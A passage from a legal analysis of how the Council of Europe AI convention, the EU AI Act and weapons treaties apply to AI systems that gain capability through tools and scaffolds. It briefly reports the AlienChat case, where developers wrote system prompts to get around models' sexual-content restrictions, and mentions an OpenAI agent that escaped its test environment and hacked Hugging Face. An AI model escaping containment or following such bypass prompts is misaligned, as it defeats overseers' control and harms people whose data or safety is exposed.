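Articles 14 and 15 also affect what an inspector would have to examine. Article 14 requires documentation of systems that could significantly affect human rights and of how people use them. Authorised bodies must receive this information, and people must receive enough of it to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects people's rights. The drafters suggest human review of decisions and, where appropriate, built-in limits that the system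 cannot override. To check such a limit on the benefits assistant, an inspector would look at the scaffold, the payment permissions and the officials' power to stop a payment, and would learn little from the weights.

### Who checks compliance

The convention has no international inspectors. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one independent body, or some similar mechanism, with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. The party can create a new body or use an existing one, such as its data protection authority. The drafters also accept an oversight function inside a government department if it is sufficiently independent. Stoyanova points out that the drafters ask for distance from the executive and the legislature but do not mention private companies.

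Governments would also meet in a Conference of the Parties. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to the conference on what it has done about public and private activities. These reports concern national measures, so a government could submit one without listing any AI systems. The conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. If two parties disagree, Article 29 directs them to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means.

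The explanatory report's status matters even for calling a meeting, because the report and the treaty differ on the rules. Under Article 23, the Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the conference whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks. According to the explanatory report, the conference can meet only after such a request, but the treaty would presumably prevail.

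The convention does not require an organisation to notify anyone when it connects a model to new equipment. Some parties may introduce such a duty when they implement Articles 14 and 16, so what an inspector can see depends on national law.

### Whether the lifecycle reaches added tools

The lifecycle definition solves one problem with the AI Act's model rules, which usually leave the duties with the original developer when someone else adds tools. Under the convention, adding tools is a lifecycle activity, and the state where it happens may have to address it.

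Article 3(1) limits the convention to activities with "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The drafters say that the treaty is not meant to regulate AI technologies as such. A large increase in capability is therefore not enough to bring a system into scope. For example, raising an AI purchasing agent's spending limit greatly increases what it can do, but would rarely threaten anyone's human rights.

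This condition may exclude less than it seems. Stoyanova notes that Article 3(1) requires only a potential to interfere, with no minimum level of harm and no strict causal link. A system that combined a model with a laboratory robot and could make a toxic chemical would arguably have the potential to interfere with the human right to life. On this reading, many of the most dangerous capabilities that come from tools would fall within the convention's scope, although no court has ruled on the question.

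The convention is weaker on what happens once a system is in scope. It has no capability threshold, so no particular level of performance obliges a state to act. One state might require tests of every new laboratory connection while another publishes voluntary guidance, and both could argue that they had complied.

A state may also be able to defend itself by showing that it didn't know about a risk. Stoyanova explains that a failure to prevent harm is not automatically a violation of human rights law. It depends partly on whether the state knew or should have known about the risk, and whether it would have been reasonable to act. A private organisation running a downloaded model on its own machines has no duty under the convention to tell the state about its tools, so the state may never find out. It would then have a good argument that it hadn't broken its obligations. The convention's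 wide definition is therefore much less useful when the original developer cannot see how the model is being used either.

### The dispute over flexibility

Earlier drafts were stricter. Stoyanova compared the published versions and found that the first, from June 2022, defined "AI provider" and "AI user" and applied directly to private companies. It gave people specific rights, such as access to records and human review of decisions. It also distinguished levels of risk and gave national supervisory authorities procedures that could lead to bans. The drafters had dropped the risk levels by early 2023, and the definitions and specific rights by July of that year.

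Nobody outside the negotiations can establish exactly why, because governments' positions remain confidential. Stoyanova cites claims that the United States and other countries outside the Council of Europe helped weaken the text. Eleven non-member countries took part, including Canada, Japan and Israel.

She also criticises the wording of Article 16, which refers to risks, adverse impacts and potential impacts without explaining how they differ. The difference would matter for an agent with new permissions. Giving an agent control of a payment system creates a risk immediately, but has no impact until the agent makes a wrong payment. A state that focused on impacts might wait for complaints, while one that focused on risks would want the office to assess the permission first.

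Stoyanova nevertheless argues that the convention's general duties need not be weak. She compares the convention with the AI Act. Under the Act, a system in a sensitive area, such as asylum, can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". People can argue at length over what that phrase means. The convention has no high-risk class, so a provider can't avoid its general duties by arguing that a system isn't high-risk.

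This argument is good on scope but less persuasive on duties, since a state can cover every system and still impose very few requirements on most of them. Stoyanova concedes that similar disputes about harm and its causes will return when someone has to interpret the convention's obligations. The significance tests in Articles 14 and 15 also bring back some of the vagueness she criticises in the AI Act.

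In a 2020 feasibility study summarised by Stoyanova, a Council of Europe committee gave three reasons for a framework convention: detailed obligations might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. The first reason has held up well. Drafters listing dangerous software in 2020 would probably not have included coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, but a treaty about activities can cover them without amendment.

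The convention's general wording could also become more specific. The preamble allows for further instruments on particular issues, so the parties could later negotiate one on agents or on connections to critical equipment. The European Court of Human Rights could turn a broad principle such as human oversight into a concrete requirement for a particular kind of system, since it regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the court had not yet decided a case about harm from AI, though it had ruled on facial recognition.

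### The hypothetical model in civilian use

The hypothetical model's training compute makes no difference under the convention, so a much smaller model would raise the same legal questions in the same settings. The table covers the first four settings, on the assumption that the organisations are civilian. The fifth setting is use by a defence ministry, and the convention excludes national defence.

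| Setting | Lifecycle activity | When human rights could be at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chat interface | Development, supply and deployment | People reveal private information or mistake the system for a person |
| 2. Search over internal documents | Data processing and deployment | The documents include staff or patient records |
| 3. Code execution and external software | Development and deployment, possibly a restart | The system changes records that affect someone's benefits, job or liberty |
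| 4. Live sensors and authority to give orders | Deployment and operation, very likely a restart | The system watches people or directs what they do |

The duties in the fourth setting depend heavily on who runs the system. If a city used it to watch public squares and dispatch police, the state would have to apply the whole convention. It would need measures to assess and document the risks, monitor the system and, where appropriate, test it. Connecting the system to the cameras would count as part of its lifecycle even though nobody had trained anything.

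If a private warehouse used similar equipment to monitor workers and assign their tasks, how the convention applied would depend on the state's declaration. Norway would apply the convention's principles and obligations to the company, Ukraine would choose other measures, and the EU would rely on the AI Act. An automated quarry with no people in it might be outside the convention if the system had no realistic way of harming anyone.

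### Signatures and ratification

The convention was not yet in force in late 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. By late October, the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, from the EU.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, since the EU is not one.

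Fifteen Council of Europe member states have signed, among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other signatories are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. No EU country has signed separately, and China has not signed. The hope that a flexible treaty would attract more countries has been partly fulfilled for signatures but hardly at all for ratifications.

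Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four more countries had ratified before the end of October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Until it enters into force, its duties do not bind any state or the EU.

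## The EU AI Act's rules for systems and the split of duties between firms

The EU AI Act also regulates AI systems. Its rules for them cover what a company builds around a model, including the scaffold, the tools and the connections to other software, even if the work involves no training. How strict the rules are depends mainly on what the system is for, so a small program that ranks job applicants can be subject to stricter system rules than an agent that can break into computer networks. The European Parliament's research service describes the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

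### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation. It sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and makes chatbot providers tell people they are dealing with AI. Most other systems face no specific requirements. While preparing the law, the European Commission estimated that these would make up 85% of all systems.

A system can become high-risk in two ways:

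- It is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment under EU safety law, such as a medical device, or is such a product itself.
- Its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, keep logs, use suitable data, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. These duties do not depend on training compute or test scores.

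The class also does not depend on how much authority the system has. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) give intended purpose an important role, and the law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement does not affect classification under them. The benefits assistant from the previous section would probably be high-risk whether it recommended decisions or made them, though it would need different oversight if it decided alone.

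The Act's rules for products give more weight to the consequences of failure. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act's definition of a safety component. A system that only improves convenience or efficiency does not count as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that adjusts a lift's motor to save electricity could qualify if a mistake might injure passengers.

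The hypothetical model's first three settings would be high-risk only if an organisation used them for something on the list, such as assessing people's credit. The fourth setting, with its live sensors and authority to give orders, would also be high-risk only for a listed use, such as identifying people from camera footage or serving as a safety component of a power grid. An automated quarry would mostly come under separate rules, because the Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, and these should apply by August 2028.

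### The Commission's position on agents

The Act does not define an AI agent. In its published answers, the European Commission says that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and is an AI system because it usually has an interface. It concludes that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for models and systems both apply.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* reaches the same conclusion from the definition of an AI system. An agent that sends emails or changes a database influences its environment, and one that builds up memory adapts after deployment.

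The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that determine which kinds of system an assessment body may check. The list places agents among emerging technologies that no other code covers, but another code covers systems based on general-purpose models, which would include most agents. This inconsistency could affect who assesses an agent, but not whether the Act applies to it.

Critics mostly accept that agents are systems. Their objection is that the Act puts too many of them in the wrong class.

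### Whether an agent has an intended purpose

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market. An agent that can browse the web, write software and send messages has no single purpose when its provider releases it. Its risks also depend on the tools and permissions that people give it later.

An experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine illustrates how much the setting matters. An improved version, with a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Testing it only at Anthropic would have given a provider a poor idea of how it would perform at the Journal.

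The draft guidelines, published in May 2026, deal with part of this objection. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials show that a high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. The draft also treats several agents that work towards one high-risk decision as a single system, so a company could not escape the rules by dividing the work among agents.

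Tools can therefore affect classification indirectly. A provider that advertises a connection to recruitment software can hardly argue that the agent was never intended for hiring. A code interpreter would make much less difference, because it isn't tied to any particular use on the list.

A provider might also sincerely exclude hiring from its agent's intended uses in all its materials. If a small firm then uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, Article 25 could make that firm the provider of a high-risk system, because it changed the intended purpose. The firm would then need a conformity assessment for software that another company built. The Act's text covers this case well, but many small firms would not realise that they had become providers, and an authority might find out only when a rejected applicant complained.

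The guidelines will not be binding, though national authorities will probably use them as a starting point. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

### Agents outside the list

The second objection is that many agents have a clear purpose that is not on the list. *AI Agents Under EU Law* sorts agents by the field they work in, the actions they take and the people whose rights they affect. Their internal design matters much less legally, since most run the same kind of tool-calling loop. The table shows five of the paper's categories.

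| Agent | Typical actions | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks applicants | Yes |
| Finance | Checks invoices and triggers payments | If it assesses creditworthiness |
| Customer service | Answers questions and processes refunds | If it is part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Coding | Writes, runs and deploys software | Not on the list |
| Sales | Writes to customers and manages advertising | Not on the list |

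This objection is largely correct. Many of the large gains from scaffolds described earlier were in coding agents, and those gains would not move the agents into a higher class. The agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* would have stayed outside the list however much its score improved.

The European Commission reviews Annex III every year and can amend it without a new law. It could add a use, such as managing a company's network security, but a list of uses is poorly suited to an agent that is risky mainly because it is good at many things.

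Even the list of uses can be hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final, so the adopted text may have settled some of these cases. It is still unclear whether an agent that trains a company's employees counts as vocational training, and one that analyses leases could become high-risk when a dispute reaches court.

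One new rule for systems does depend on capability. The Omnibus bans systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose, but also others that meet both of these conditions:

- the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification;
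- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output and correct misuse.

A provider could therefore break the law by putting an unchanged image model in an app with weak filters, whatever purpose it declared. Legislators could have written a similar rule for other dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and it would have covered the scaffold as well as the weights. But that rule would be harder to apply, because an intimate image is recognisable from the output alone, whereas the same hacking commands may be part of an attack or an authorised security test.

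### Two providers and a deployer

When one firm trains a model and another adds tools, the Act regulates the model and the resulting system separately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes the duties of the model's provider, the system's provider, and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. One company can hold more than one of these roles.

Suppose firm A publishes the hypothetical model's weights. Firm B downloads them and builds a recruitment agent with access to an applicant database and email. Employer C uses the agent to draw up shortlists.

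| Firm | Legal role | Main duties | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Provider of the general-purpose model | Document and evaluate the model | B's tools and C's applicants |
| B | Provider of the high-risk system | Assess the system, manage risks and design the human oversight | How the model behaves in cases A never described |
| C | Deployer | Follow B's instructions, assign competent supervisors and monitor the system | How the model or the scaffold works |

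Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", because no firm sees the whole. B has to manage the risks of the whole agent, but the Act does not require A to disclose enough about the model for B to do this well. C is closest to the consequences but usually knows the least about the technology. If the agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the cause may lie in the model, the database connection or C's settings, and the evidence may be spread across all three firms.

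They also criticise the Act for requiring B to specify oversight measures without clearly requiring C to carry them out. This criticism seems somewhat overstated, because B can put the measures in the instructions for use, which C must follow. However, it is unclear how demanding those instructions may be.

Article 25(4) of the Act partly addresses the missing information. Anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's provider that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This is one of the few places where the Act imposes a duty on a supplier of tools. A company that sells B a search service would have to sign such an agreement.

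Free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt, so the developer of a free scaffold would not need an agreement with B. Firm A appears to need one even if its model is free, although B may have downloaded the weights without telling anyone. The article does not explain how A could make agreements with thousands of firms it does not know about.

Article 25(2) covers a related case, in which B turns a finished system, such as a general assistant, into a high-risk one. B becomes the provider, and the original provider must supply documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give B access for testing. Since the Omnibus, authorities can fine firms that breach either of these paragraphs. But the original provider has no duty to help B if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so companies have a strong incentive to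 include that restriction.

Both paragraphs apply only when the end product is high-risk. If B had built a coding agent, it would receive the documentation that model providers must give to firms that build on their models, but its tool suppliers would have no duty to tell it anything.

### What an inspector could see

For high-risk agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. It also recommends enforcing access limits outside the model. A payment system that rejects any transfer above €50 is easier to check than a prompt telling the model not to make one, and an inspector could compare such limits with the logs.

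The paper goes further and concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, because a provider must know which system it is certifying. If regulators agreed, the rules would in effect ban some recruitment agents that learn from their own past runs, but not a coding agent with the same kind of memory.

Much less public information is available about agents outside the high-risk class. Gardhouse and colleagues point to the *2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of the technical and safety features of deployed agents. The Act does not require the maker of an ordinary office agent to publish safety documents that such a catalogue could use. If a system falls within an Annex III area but its provider considers it exempt, the provider must still register it and keep its reasoning on file, though the Omnibus reduced the information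 required for registration.

### The AlienChat case

The Shanghai criminal case mentioned earlier shows how a court can hold the people who configured a system responsible without first deciding which AI rules apply to it. In May 2023, two developers launched the companionship app AlienChat. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that they connected it to overseas language models without the required security assessment or registration. They wrote system prompts that got around the models' restrictions on sexual content, and used popularity rankings and rewards to attract more users.

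When police detained the developers in April 2024, the app had 116,000 registered users. About 24,000 of them had paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees, according to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication. In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for creating pornographic material for profit.

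The OECD's case summary, *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026), reports that the court found the developers' changes to the prompts had directly enabled the illegal output. The court therefore based its verdict on the system, not the model.

Both men appealed. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court began hearing the case in mid-January 2026, then adjourned to wait for expert opinions on the technology. No later ruling appears to have been reported, so the convictions may still change.

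The experts could help determine whether the developers' prompts are to blame for the material. The prompts would be harder to blame if the models would have produced the same material under an ordinary prompt. The experts could test this by running the same models with and without the developers' prompts. They would need the versions from 2023 and 2024, which may no longer be available because the companies that host models often replace or withdraw old ones.

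The EU AI Act would have imposed few duties on AlienChat. A companion app has to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but is not high-risk for that reason alone. The part of the new ban that deals with intimate material would probably not have covered AlienChat either, because it concerns realistic depictions of real, identifiable people. The Shanghai court did not need to define an AI system, because the charge concerned the material and who had profited from it. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly suggest relying more on existing areas of law, such as contract, tort and financial regulation, to govern the settings in which agents work. But criminal law usually applies after the harm is done.

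### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators had separated it from a larger package and rushed it through to meet that deadline. The technical standards that providers need were late, and many countries had not set up their authorities.

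| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Firm B could launch its recruitment agent in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years, as long as it made no significant changes to the design. Adding a powerful new tool would plausibly end the exemption, because the exemption depends on the system's design and not on its weights.

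The other major change gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office could already supervise systems whose provider had developed the model itself. It is also responsible for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can order access to a system, demand explanations, inspect premises and fine the provider. Daily penalties for delay can reach 5% of average daily turnover.

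One regulator can now examine the weights, scaffold and tools of a product such as ChatGPT together. If an unrelated company builds a similar product on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the product. The two products might have identical capabilities, and whether one regulator could examine all the parts would then depend only on whether the same company owned the model and the product.

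The European Union also made exceptions that leave national authorities to supervise some of the most sensitive systems, even when one company supplies both the model and the system. These include systems in critical infrastructure, regulated products and the courts, as well as some that police forces, border authorities and banks provide. A power company that trained its own model and connected it to the grid would still have one regulator for the model and another for the system.

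Staffing may limit what the AI Office does with its new powers. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units that also had many other tasks. METR, which focuses almost entirely on the risks of agents built on leading models, had 30 employees.

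## Military exclusions and agreements defined by function

Even a broad definition covers little if the law or treaty excludes the most dangerous uses. The AI Act's rules for systems and the Council of Europe convention can both cover a system that gains new tools, but they mostly don't apply when a defence ministry uses it. Other agreements are defined by a function or purpose, such as poisoning people or attacking a target without human help, and cover any technology used for it.

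### What the Council of Europe convention excludes

The convention lets each party decide whether to apply it to national security activities, but excludes national defence. Under Article 3(2), in the text reproduced by the European Commission, a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. Under Article 3(4), "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A country can regulate its army's AI under its own laws, but the convention doesn't require it to.

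The Council of Europe's explanatory report says the defence wording comes from the organisation's statute, which keeps defence out of its remit. The exclusion therefore probably reflects the limits of the organisation's mandate more than any view about the risks of military AI. The report adds that other international law still covers AI in defence.

The security exclusion depends on the activity, regardless of who carries it out. A private contractor that runs surveillance for an intelligence service can be exempt from the treaty, while ordinary police work is covered unless national security is at stake. A system used for both national security and other purposes is covered insofar as it is intended for the other purposes. If one system schedules ships for a port authority and tracks them for an intelligence service, the treaty applies to the scheduling, and the state can exempt the tracking.

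The treaty defines neither national security nor national defence. A government could argue that scheduling ships is also a security matter because the port would be important in a war, and no international body could overrule it.

### The AI Act's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to both public and private bodies, and to both modified and unmodified systems. Recital 24 covers systems that serve both civilian and military purposes. The table shows how the recital applies to some hypothetical products.

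| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A firm supplies a targeting system only to armies | No |
| A firm sells a drone navigation system to armies and farmers | Yes, to the firm and the farmers, but not to the armies' use |
| An army starts using a civilian translation system | Not to the army's use |
| A rescue service borrows a military surveillance system after a flood | Yes, and the rescue service must make sure the system complies |

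The word "exclusively" prevents a supplier from escaping the Act by finding one military customer. But the exclusion depends only on purpose, so the same system can move in and out of scope without any change to its parts. An army could spend years adding sensors and software to a system without any assessment under the Act. If a police force then took over the system, it would have to show that the whole system complied, probably without having seen most of the development records.

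### Whether a ministry's use frees the model's developer

Article 2(3) excludes systems for military use but doesn't mention general-purpose models. This matters if a ministry downloads a model from a developer that has duties under the Act.

The wording of Article 2(3) suggests that the developer keeps those duties. Wernick and Meding (2026) explain in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that the Act's research exclusions cover both systems and models. Legislators named models in those exclusions and could have done the same in Article 2(3). The rules for models also take effect when the developer places the model on the market, and a ministry's later download doesn't undo that.

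A developer could reply that Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, whoever they entrust with the work. Recital 24 adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. It would be odd to exclude an entire weapon system and still regulate the model inside it. The argument is reasonable for a model trained for a single ministry, since the developer would otherwise have to give the AI Office documents about a military project. It is much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because the Office would be regulating a public release.

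Scholars seem to have written little on this question, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Wernick and Meding explicitly leave Article 2(3) out of their analysis. Most likely, the developer of a publicly available model still has its duties, while the developer of a purely military model may not have them.

Even then, those duties would reveal little about what the ministry had built. The Code of Practice requires developers that have signed it to reassess a model after learning of a material change in how people use the model, but the ministry has no duty to tell them of such a change. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

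### Research and testing

The AI Act has two research exclusions. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before release. Wernick and Meding argue that publication can end this protection, because uploading a model to a site such as Hugging Face may count as placing it on the market. Researchers could then have the same duties as companies for publishing code and models, which is normal practice in their field.

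Adding a tool to an unreleased model doesn't count as placing it on the market. It could still matter under Article 2(8), whose exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though legislators may not have had experimental agents with internet access in mind.

Article 3(3) of the convention handles this case better. It excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Giving an experimental agent access to live websites could therefore bring the test into scope. The OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face is a plausible example, because such a break-in can expose people's private data. The test would be covered only if the convention were in force and applied where the test took place.

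### A weapon defined by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how an agreement can define what it covers by purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

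Under this criterion, a waterworks can keep tonnes of chlorine to purify drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army puts it in bombs to gas people.

The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, but these only determine which chemicals countries must declare and inspectors must check. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. It was still a chemical weapon because of what they intended to do with it. The convention's members added Novichok agents to the strictest schedule the following year.

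The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". An AI agreement with a similar rule would apply in the same way whether a dangerous capability came from the weights, a scaffold or a radar feed, so nobody would have to decide whether the model had become a new one.

The disadvantage is that countries can disagree for a long time about which purposes the agreement allows. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exception for law enforcement allowed such chemicals. The convention's members needed a vote to decide, in December 2021, that spraying them as aerosols was not a permitted use.

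Purpose would also be harder to establish for AI than for chemicals. Thiodiglycol is both an ink solvent and an ingredient of mustard gas, so an inspector would have reason to suspect a firm that stores fifty tonnes of it but makes little ink. Quantity is not a useful clue for software, because copies cost almost nothing, and the same system can plan both food deliveries and air strikes. An inspector would have to infer the system's purpose from logs, contracts and connected equipment.

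### Autonomous weapons defined by capability

Governments in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons chose to characterise these weapons by their capability. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on a working characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Nearly 130 countries supported the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

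*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes a definition of such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The characterisation doesn't mention AI, training or computation, and Nigeria's delegate praised it as technologically neutral, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate. A 1980s air defence system that runs on fixed rules could therefore meet the same test as a new drone with a neural network. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the definitions in American policy also depend mainly on what the human operator does, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

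Some delegations wanted the test to depend on what a weapon was designed to do. Ireland objected that this would create a loophole. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record, just before the group adopted the text, that "is capable of" applies to the whole sentence and that a system's design purpose and primary function do not matter. Under that reading, an army could not exempt an armed drone by calling it a surveillance aircraft if the drone could also find and kill people on its own.

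#### How integration brings a system into scope

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. Sari argues that under that wording, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it.

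The chair said that "operating together" has the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, software elsewhere may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. These parts can change from one attack to the next, so people can't always tell in advance which combination is the weapon system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons. If being able to contribute is enough to make equipment part of a weapon system, countries may have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon.

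Of the definitions discussed so far, this looser wording is the most useful for capability that comes from integration. Someone could create a lethal autonomous weapon system by connecting an unchanged model to a radar and a missile launcher. It would not matter who had developed the model or whether its weights were public. But an inspector would need to know how the whole network was connected at a particular moment, and a log might be the only record of that.

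#### Where the human steps in

The characterisation excludes some weapons whose targets people have chosen. The chair gave the example of a particular military formation that the people planning an attack have identified. If they specify only a category of targets and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system is not excluded. So a missile sent against three identified tanks could be excluded, while one sent to find any tanks in a valley would not be. Ireland and other countries worried that the operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels.

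Systems that only recommend targets are a bigger gap. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier draft would not have covered AI decision-support systems like those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have each been a Pentagon official or adviser, agree in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that these are not weapon systems, because people decide whether to accept the recommendations and pass the targets to whoever operates the weapons.

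That distinction makes sense when officers have time to consider each recommendation, but less so when they approve a long list without checking it, even though a person still comes between the software and the weapon. If the army later lets the software send targets directly to armed drones, that change of permissions alone could turn the software and drones together into an autonomous weapon system.

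The capability test might even apply before the army makes that change. If a system has an automatic mode that is switched off, it is arguably already capable of attacking without human intervention. If engineers would have to write new software first, it probably isn't. The chair's recorded understandings don't address either case.

The gap for decision support matters especially for general-purpose models. Horowitz and Kahn point out that software running on a weapon usually needs to do a narrow job reliably, and say it is not yet clear what a large language model would add. Including one would also make the weapon much harder to test. For now, such a model seems more likely to help people choose targets than to control a missile, so the characterisation would often not cover it.

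Unclear terms have already caused trouble outside the talks. A public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about the difference between "fully autonomous weapons", the phrase Anthropic's chief executive used, and "autonomous weapon systems", the Pentagon's term. According to Horowitz and Kahn, people use such terms for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides on its own whom to kill.

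### The 2026 Review Conference

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the September text would lead to negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had warned governments not to narrow the draft characterisation. The final version did add loss of life to the main definition, although a weapon that can kill still counts even when used only to destroy an object. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

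The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without launching negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But decisions required consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Russia also reportedly objected to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", which delegates removed. Governments agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and have not settled whether it will be binding.

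The characterisation therefore creates no obligations yet. Shortly before the group adopted the report by consensus in September, Türkiye stressed that the characterisation was only descriptive. It also said that nothing in the report should require countries to share source code or training data. If an eventual agreement followed that position, inspectors would have to judge a weapon mainly by its components, connections and behaviour. A capability test suits that kind of inspection better than a training-based test would, though source code would still help show whether a weapon had a hidden automatic mode.

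### The declaration on military AI

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is not legally binding.

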